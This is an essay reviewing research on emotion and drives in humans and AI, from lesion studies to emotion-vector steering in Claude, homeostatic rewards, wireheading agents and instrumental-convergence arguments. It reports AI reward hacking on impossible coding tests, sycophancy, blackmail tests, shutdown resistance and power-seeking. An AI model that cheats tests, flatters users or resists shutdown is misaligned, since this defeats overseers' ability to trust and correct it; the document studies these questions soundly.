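Engineers have built robots that respond in simple ways to their own condition. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots that move less, and more cautiously, as their batteries run down. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sensors for pain and pleasure could be a basis for artificial emotions. It also hypothesises that general intelligence needs a body, because the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have one. That reason is weaker now that AI can do research mathematics without a body. A robot working alone on another planet would probably benefit from monitoring its own condition, but a theorem-proving program can be trained by rewarding correct proofs, without being at risk itself.

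### What patients lost and kept

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task to study patients like Elliot. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. The two bad decks pay $100 a card, but their losses total $1,250 over ten cards, leaving the player $250 worse off. The two good decks pay only $50 a card, but their losses total $250 over ten cards, leaving the player $250 better off. Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the bad ones.

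Three years later the team measured how much players' palms sweated, and regularly stopped the game to ask what they understood. The ten healthy players began to sweat when about to draw from a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, before they could explain why. The six patients did not sweat in anticipation. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but went on choosing them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that healthy players relied on unconscious bodily signals. They repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge good enough to explain their choices. So players might sweat because they know that a deck is risky.

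They also suggested that the patients might have failed because the task requires reversing a preference, which is difficult for people with this kind of damage. The bad decks look better at first, and one of them doesn't produce its first $1,250 loss until the ninth card. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that heavy losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. They could evidently rank the decks by their results, as long as they didn't first have to unlearn a preference. Elliot's difficulties went far beyond a card game, though, so a problem with reversal may not explain all of them.

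People with spinal cord injuries or failing autonomic nerves, which control the internal organs, get less feedback from their bodies but have performed normally on the gambling task. Damasio can reply that other nerves still carry some feedback, or that the "as if" loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily state, makes up for the lost feedback. But if a simulation is enough, the decision needs a prediction of how good or bad an option will be, which a machine could make without a body.

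A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman known as S.M. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to an exotic pet shop. She had always said she hated snakes, but she held one for several minutes and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones. At a haunted house she led the way and startled an actor by poking him in the head. Horror films didn't frighten her either, though other films made her happy, sad or disgusted. Her intelligence is in the normal range, but she tends not to avoid danger, and people have threatened her with a knife and with a gun.

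Two years later the team had S.M. and two other people without working amygdalae breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which causes a sense of suffocation. All three panicked. The amygdala therefore seems necessary for fear of threats that a person sees or hears, but a threat from inside the body can cause fear without it.

In 2013 Damasio and colleagues described a patient, B., whose brain infection had destroyed both insulae, folds of cortex that receive signals from the internal organs. He still showed and reported pain, pleasure, happiness and sadness. The insula had been a leading candidate for the basis of conscious feeling, and Gros relies on this idea in his 2021 paper. Damasio thinks the brainstem can produce basic feelings, though other surviving areas may have contributed to B.'s.

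| Damage | What failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Managing everyday life, reversing a preference, sweating before a risky choice | Intelligence, memory, ranking decks when losses came early |
| Both amygdalae (S.M.) | Fear of outside threats, avoiding danger | Intelligence, other emotions, panic at suffocation |
| Both insulae (B.) | Recognising tastes; he also lost much of his memory through damage elsewhere | Pain, pleasure, happiness, sadness |
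| Spinal cord or autonomic nerves | Much of the feedback from the body | Learning to choose the good decks |

Lesion evidence has its usual limits, and none of these patients lacked emotion altogether. Their cases show that abstract reasoning can survive the loss of fear, or of normal gut feelings, while practical judgement suffers, but not how a mind that never had any emotion would manage.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

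Language models have no body, but they often write as if they were pleased or worried. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the cause inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They drew up a list of 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. Each emotion's vector was

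(average activation in that emotion's stories) − (average across all the emotions).

The team also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral dialogues. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that they had taken a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, though the rest of the message stayed the same.

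To see whether the vectors affected choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (*r* = 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (*r* = −0.74).

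They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested this way, steering changed the model's preferences more when the vector had been a better predictor of them (*r* = 0.85).

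This is good evidence that the vectors can influence choices. However, the added vector was half as large as the model's typical activations, and the team applied it to the words describing the activity. It may have made the activity seem more pleasant or hostile without producing anything like a mood.

Much weaker steering changed more serious behaviour. The team gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases, which is a form of reward hacking. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the team subtracted the "desperate" vector, at a tenth of the size of typical activations, and about 70 per cent when they added it. The same change with "calm" reduced cheating from about 65 to 10 per cent. In some of the cases where "desperate" caused cheating,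 the model's reasoning was composed and methodical, so a developer who only read the text would have seen no sign of desperation.

Steering towards pleasant emotions such as "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), while steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but the model steered towards "loving" called the paintings a gift.

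The researchers found no sign of a persistent emotional state. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model also uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories. The researchers trained a separate detector to find emotions that a speaker wasn't expressing. It worked well on dialogues like its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

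Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a language model can look back at earlier text, so it may not have to stay sad to keep responding sadly. If so, lasting moods may be partly a way for brains to carry information forward, and a machine with an exact record of the conversation could do without them.

### Replications and criticism

Other researchers have found similar vectors in smaller models. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, extracted vectors for all 171 emotions from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and confirmed that they were related to the model's preferences. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million weights. Emotion vectors evidently don't require a very capable model, so they may have more to do with human text than with intelligence.

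Steering shows that adding a vector can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model needs that vector. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tested for need by removing emotion directions from two small models and asking them to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. On one standard dataset, this reduced accuracy by only 0.66 and 0.57 percentage points more than removing random directions did, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss was larger on a dataset of tweets. The models may have stored the same information elsewhere, but these directions don't seem essential even for recognising sentiment.

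In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that a model could have emotions without a body or conscious feeling, but they don't think Claude has been shown to have them. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares action for as long as the episode lasts. They argue that the structure of Claude's processing is fixed, so its vectors only change what it writes, as any other feature of the context would.

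A language model's structure is fixed, but how much weight it gives each earlier piece of text depends on its current activations, which an emotion vector changes. Steering with the "afraid" vector could therefore narrow the model's attention, and researchers could test this directly.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's review of this research, Williams (2026) asks whether such states work like pleasure and displeasure, which make an animal seek more or less of something. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive, the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced the rate of blackmail, so the difference between pleasant and unpleasant can't explain the effect. And because the model uses the same vectors for everyone, they may be closer to beliefs about what a character feels, just as an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. Williams considers the evidence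 for pleasure and displeasure in language models insufficient, but he doesn't rule them out.

In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and found that the models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as unpleasant. Williams replies that the models might simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, and might rate those conversations low and end them for that reason.

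In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han and colleagues used rewards to train a small model to find its way through a maze, then extracted a vector for reaching a penalised square. Adding this vector made the model express self-doubt, backtrack and refuse requests, even on tasks unrelated to mazes. It had the same effects on a copy that had not been trained on the maze. The model therefore already had a general signal for how well things were going, which the maze training used. The signal could have come from human text or from the model's earlier training as an assistant.

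In work that Williams also describes, Gilg and colleagues found the closest thing to a general scale of value. Steering a model along a single direction could make it choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. But removing that direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices, and steering had no effect in a larger model.

### Required, copied, or copied and put to use

These results have three possible explanations. Emotion may be necessary for capability, so that any sufficiently capable system would develop it. Language models may instead have copied it from human text, as they copy a literary style, without relying on it for anything else. Or they may have copied it and then come to use it when deciding what to do.

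The evidence suggests that the vectors came from copying. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Claude study, reports that the model largely inherited them from pretraining, and that its later training as an assistant changed when they became active. For example, the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors became more active, and the "enthusiastic" vector became less active. Copying is also to be expected, because representing emotions helps a model predict what people will write.

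However, a model that had only copied a style wouldn't cheat more often when researchers made it more "desperate", so the third reading fits the evidence on Claude best, at least for some of its behaviour. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the vectors would be something like exaptations, because training produced them for predicting text and they now also guide the model's actions.

The first reading is hard to support for anything beyond signals that rank options and, in a changing world, interrupt what the system is doing. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, needed a signal of how well it was doing, in the form of an estimate of its chance of winning from each position, but it didn't need anything like grief or pride. Engineers who deliberately add emotion to AI haven't shown that it is generally necessary. Li and colleagues describe a memory system whose accuracy rose from 46.1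 to 51.1 per cent on one dataset and from 80.0 to 89.3 per cent on another when it tagged memories with emotion, but both datasets were about recognising emotions, which gave the tags an obvious advantage.

A direct test would be to train two language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text stripped of emotion. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to remove an equal amount of unemotional text from the first model's data. They would then use rewards to train both models on long tasks with deadlines, unexpected dangers and competing goals. Finally, they would look for internal states that changed the models' priorities and disable those states to see what failed.

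| Reading | Model trained without emotional text | Ordinary model with its emotion vectors disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Develops equivalent states during the tasks, or does badly | Does badly on demanding tasks |
| Copied only | Lacks such states and does as well | Changes its tone at most |
| Copied and put to use | Lacks such states and does as well, perhaps by using other signals | Makes different choices, but might recover with more training |

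Removing emotion from the text would be the hardest part. Deleting emotional words wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic's team extracted its emotion vectors from stories that never named the emotion. People's fears and attachments also affect what they buy, whom they trust and which laws they write, so a thorough filter might remove most of what a model could learn about people. A model trained on the filtered text might then fail at running a company because it didn't understand its customers, which would be weak evidence that it needed emotions of its own.

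Researchers could avoid this by training agents in a simulated world with no human data. Suppose danger repeatedly came to trigger a lasting state that narrowed the agents' attention and that they needed to complete their tasks. That would be much better evidence that some tasks require something like fear, though it wouldn't show that the agents felt afraid.

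## Where drives come from and how they would shape an AI's values

An AI that acts in the world needs some basis for preferring one outcome to another. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes writes that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by reward, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. A score for winning at chess is enough of a basis, so an AI doesn't need hunger or any other animal drive.

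### Rewards that run out

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain mathematically how an animal's needs could produce its rewards. The body tries to hold variables such as temperature and blood sugar at a set point. The drive, *D*, is the distance between the body's current state and that set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

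reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

Their formula allows several measures of distance. A simple one, for a single variable, is the square of the difference. Suppose the set point is 10, the animal's level is 6, and each meal adds 2. The drive starts at 4², or 16.

| Meal | Level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Homeostatic reward | Reward that never saturates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
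| Second | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 12 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

The third meal gives negative reward because it takes the animal past its set point. However many meals the animal eats, its total reward can't exceed 16, the drive it started with. If the reward never saturated, the hundredth meal would be as attractive as the first. Likewise, an AI rewarded for every dollar of profit would always get more reward by making more profit.

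Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises homeostatic reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose one animal eats its first two meals straight away, and another stays at level 6 for ten time steps before eating them. Both collect a total reward of 16, so the second animal would have no reason to hurry if timing made no difference. If each step of delay takes 10 per cent off a reward's value, the first animal gets 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 and the second about 5.4.

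The theory also covers actions an animal takes before it needs anything. In an older experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with a homeostatic reward learned to warm up in advance too.

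### A satisfied agent that doesn't do its job

Some AI safety researchers favour rewards that an agent can get enough of, because it then has less reason to do anything extreme. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether such a reward also keeps an agent working at its task. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They received a reward for finishing and also had three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it is a form of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and ignored food.

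Each need started at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and no agent could earn more than that from its needs. After one press, further presses could only win back what the agent had lost as its needs grew again. The best plan was to press once or twice and then finish the task. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, this plan earned at least 1.46, about twice what an agent could get without finishing.

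The agents didn't find this plan. Those with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. They kept choosing their actions almost at random and didn't even learn to press the button efficiently. In one comparison, agents with no needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with needs and a button in 1 of 20. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents with the button learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

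A limit on reward therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, even when the best plan under that reward is harmless. The experiment used small networks and one standard training method, so a more capable learner might well have found that harmless plan.

### Four sources of a drive

Metoyer built needs into the agents. An AI could also acquire something like a drive because training rewards it, because the AI learns it from human text, or because it helps the AI reach other goals. These sources can produce the same behaviour for a while, such as resistance to being switched off, but when we would expect the behaviour to stop depends on its source.

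| Source | Why an AI might resist being switched off | What might end the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Designers build it in | Its reward function includes staying intact, as in a robot that monitors its own damage | Removing that part of the reward and retraining |
| Training rewards it | Systems that kept running finished more tasks and earned more reward | Rewarding systems that let people stop them |
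| Human text | It has learned to write and act like people, who fear death | Training it towards a different character |
| A means to other goals | It can't reach its goal once it is off | A goal that it has completed, or that shutdown would serve |

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models resisted shutdown in tests. This resistance could come from training by reward, the human text they were trained on, planning towards a goal, or a mixture of these.

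If designers build a drive in, the AI would probably care about whatever their formula measures, and Metoyer's button shows how easily that can differ from what the designers intended. Drives that come from training by reward are harder to predict, because a system can learn to pursue anything that regularly accompanied reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a world with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

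Some of Metoyer's agents also learned a habit that didn't serve their reward. With no button to press, they repeatedly relieved one need, for example by dropping the key and picking it up, while their other needs went unmet. Metoyer replayed nine of these agents on 200 layouts. Their average total reward was −0.94, and they didn't do better on any layout than an agent that finished the task. So someone who knew the exact reward function could still have been wrong about what the agents would end up doing.

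Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from such failures, because the examples come from very simple systems and because training on a wide range of situations makes a goal less likely to generalise badly. That seems right for keys and chests, which any language model could tell apart. His argument is less reassuring for goals that are hard to tell apart even in varied training, such as being honest and appearing honest to whoever gives the reward.

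### Values learned from human text

If a language model gets its values from text, it should have a patchwork of human values, including kindness and fear of death, and the mixture should change with what it reads and which character it is playing.

Researchers have recently tried to measure these values by asking models to choose between two statements at a time. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, reports that larger models choose more consistently and less often have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A single scale of value also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they get larger.

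Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that this test was hard enough. A model that prefers one thing to another should still prefer the first if it improves, so they arranged statements in ladders of seven steps, each step better than the last. To invent an example, a ladder might run from curing a mild rash to curing a fatal disease, with each step compared to a new park for a city. A model with coherent values should choose the cure at least as often at each step as at the step below.

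The team compared each of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, which gave 3,000 tests per model. A model passed a test only if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never fell from one rung to the next one up.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason helped every model, but the largest wasn't the most coherent. The test fails a whole ladder for a single small dip, yet it would pass a model that always chose the park, so the percentages don't directly measure how firmly a model holds its values. Still, the results suggest that the models' preferences are more like opinions a person forms when asked than like hunger, which reliably makes food attractive.

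A small amount of text can also shift what a model favours. *Bioalignment* (2026) reports that further training on a few million tokens (fragments of text) made language models' answers more optimistic that biology could solve future problems. But the test used only 50 questions, the models had no more than three billion weights, and nobody knows whether the change would affect what a model does.

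Thorstad relies on such values in replying to a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. It had evidently learned in training that a request to cure cancer comes with unstated limits. But a model's account of what it would do is weaker evidence than its actions. For example, the Claude model that cheated on impossible programming tasks could presumably have explained why cheating is wrong.

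### Self-protection as a means to an end

An AI could also come to protect itself without fearing death. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explained why in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis.

1. An AI has a goal that extends into the future, such as winning as many games of chess as possible.
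2. For almost any such goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable, and gains money, energy and computing power.
3. The AI is capable enough to work this out.
4. It takes whatever actions best serve its goal.
5. Nothing else that it values outweighs the benefit of these actions.
6. It will therefore resist being switched off or reprogrammed, and it will take resources from others if it can.

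In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compared the resulting chess robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He called these tendencies drives, but they differ from hunger, which persists even when a person has decided to fast. A tendency that comes only from planning should vanish once it stops being useful. If the chess robot expected a better robot to take over its games, it might switch itself off without hesitation.

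Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but doesn't think this makes AI likely to seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So he rejects the fifth premise as a general assumption. Most people want to be paid but few want to rule the world, and even an AI that sought some power might similarly not seek enough to disempower humanity.

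He also criticises a mathematical version of the argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is the best policy for most possible reward functions. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state gets a different reward at random. There is then only a one in ten chance that being switched off has the highest reward.

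Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large set of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland had 91 states and the outside world still had nine, the best state would be in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents should want to go there and never leave. If that seems absurd because the dreams are all much alike, then we can't predict what an agent will want from the number of states. The reasoning also assumes that rewards are assigned at random, which developers don't do.

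Dreamland is a good objection to arguments that count reward functions, but Omohundro's original argument requires only an agent with a particular long-term goal that it can't pursue when it is off. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and leaving less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power is partly true but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents people worry about most.

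Byrnes puts more weight on the first premise. In his view, the danger comes from preferences about how the world will be weeks, months or years from now. People also have other kinds of preference, such as wanting to keep a promise because they made it, and an AI could have a mixture too. But he doubts that developers could avoid the problem by leaving out long-term preferences altogether, because an AI that didn't want to get things done would be less competitive than one that did.

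The argument gives us good reason to expect some self-protection from an AI that pursues long-term goals. How far the AI would go to protect itself depends on what else it values.

### Copying human social drives or choosing drives for control

Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026) describes two ways to give a brain-like AI acceptable values. Developers could decide what they want the AI to do, such as designing a better solar cell without disastrous side effects, and choose its reward function and other controls to produce that motivation. Or they could work out which inherited drives make people care about one another and give the AI similar ones. They would presumably try to leave out rage, pleasure in other people's misfortune and the lust for power.

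He sees serious risks in both. Nobody knows whether it is possible to control such an AI's motivation precisely, and there is no example of it in nature. The controls would probably also slow the AI down, for instance by making it wait for human approval, so competing companies would be tempted to loosen them gradually.

Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful about copying human social drives, which at least already exist. But neuroscientists would probably understand them only in part, and an AI with a partial copy, no human body and a very different upbringing could turn out unlike any person. Its developers couldn't then predict its behaviour from how people behave. Byrnes thinks compassion and the urge to pick fights depend on separate circuits, so developers could weaken one and strengthen the other, although with side effects. Other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. Competition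 is a danger here too, because a ruthless version might make more money than a generous one.

A loving upbringing wouldn't be enough by itself. Wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes from birth have sometimes caused terrible injuries, because they lacked the drives that make a human child respond to such care. Raising an AI this way could also be impractical. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AI might run a thousand times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with human parents would take up most of its training time, so he suggests it might learn mainly by watching videos of people.

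Since he can't yet tell which approach would work, he recommends research on both. Developers could also combine them, for example by giving a closely controlled AI some social drives in case the controls fail.

### Do values come from drives or from data?

Today's language models usually act helpfully and decline to hurt people, even though they have no hypothalamus and nobody has copied human social instincts into them. This is evidence against the view that kindness has to come from inherited drives. An alternative view is that an AI's values come mainly from its training data and the later training developers use to shape its character. Ajayi and colleagues cite work suggesting that models learn many possible characters from text and that these correspond to stable patterns inside the network. If so, developers may only need to bring out a good character, which seems much easier than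 building one from brainstem circuits.

Byrnes accepts that language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way. He attributes this to imitation, since they learned to produce what a person would have written. He thinks this dependence on imitation also stops them from working things out far beyond what people already know, and that the AI that overcomes this limit will learn mainly by reward. Its values would then depend on its reward function, and we could infer little about that AI from the good behaviour of language models.

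The mathematical discoveries of 2026 count against the limit he describes. His worry remains, though, because training by reward probably helped the models make those discoveries. A model that gets a decent character from human text and is then trained heavily for results could keep that character, or it could gradually lose whatever gets in the way of reward. Preference tests show that models' values can be changed, but not which kind of training affects them more in the long run.

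### Would an AI without animal drives be safer?

Omitting some animal drives would probably make an AI safer. An AI without rage, envy or a fear of death would have fewer reasons to harm people, and designers have no obvious need to include any of these. But Omohundro was worried about an AI whose only drive is to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that nothing in the chess robot's goal gives it a reason not to murder, and he recommends giving such systems cooperative goals as well as constraining them with laws.

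Understanding what other people need may not be enough to make an AI kind, even if it is very intelligent. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a very simple version of this idea with two simulated agents that lost energy over time. Only one of them had food, and at each step it could eat or pass the food to its partner. When its reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared. Letting it see its partner's energy level made no real difference.

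The possessor began to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

The possessor with this link often passed food even when it couldn't see its partner's energy, whether or not the partner needed it. When it could also see the partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner was low. Seeing the partner's energy made the help more accurate, but the motive came from the link. In later versions, the possessor had to infer its partner's state from an outward expression. It learned to do this by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. Even then, it learned to share only if the distress it inferred counted as its own.

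The result is partly built in, because the researchers included the partner's welfare in the reward. Agents that met repeatedly and could return favours might also learn to share for selfish reasons. But the result illustrates how an AI could understand suffering and still be indifferent to it.

Linking an AI's reward to human distress carries its own risk. If the AI judged distress by people's faces, it could increase its reward by making them smile without relieving their distress, much as Metoyer's agents could press a button. People do something similar when they look away from a beggar.

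An AI without animal drives would lack one of the main sources of human kindness and several sources of human cruelty. Language models appear to have picked up a partial substitute for these drives from human writing. A system that learned mostly by reward would have no such substitute unless its developers provided one, and self-protection and power could still be useful to it. Developers of that kind of AI can sensibly leave out hunger and rage, but omitting all concern for others would be more dangerous than including an imperfect version.
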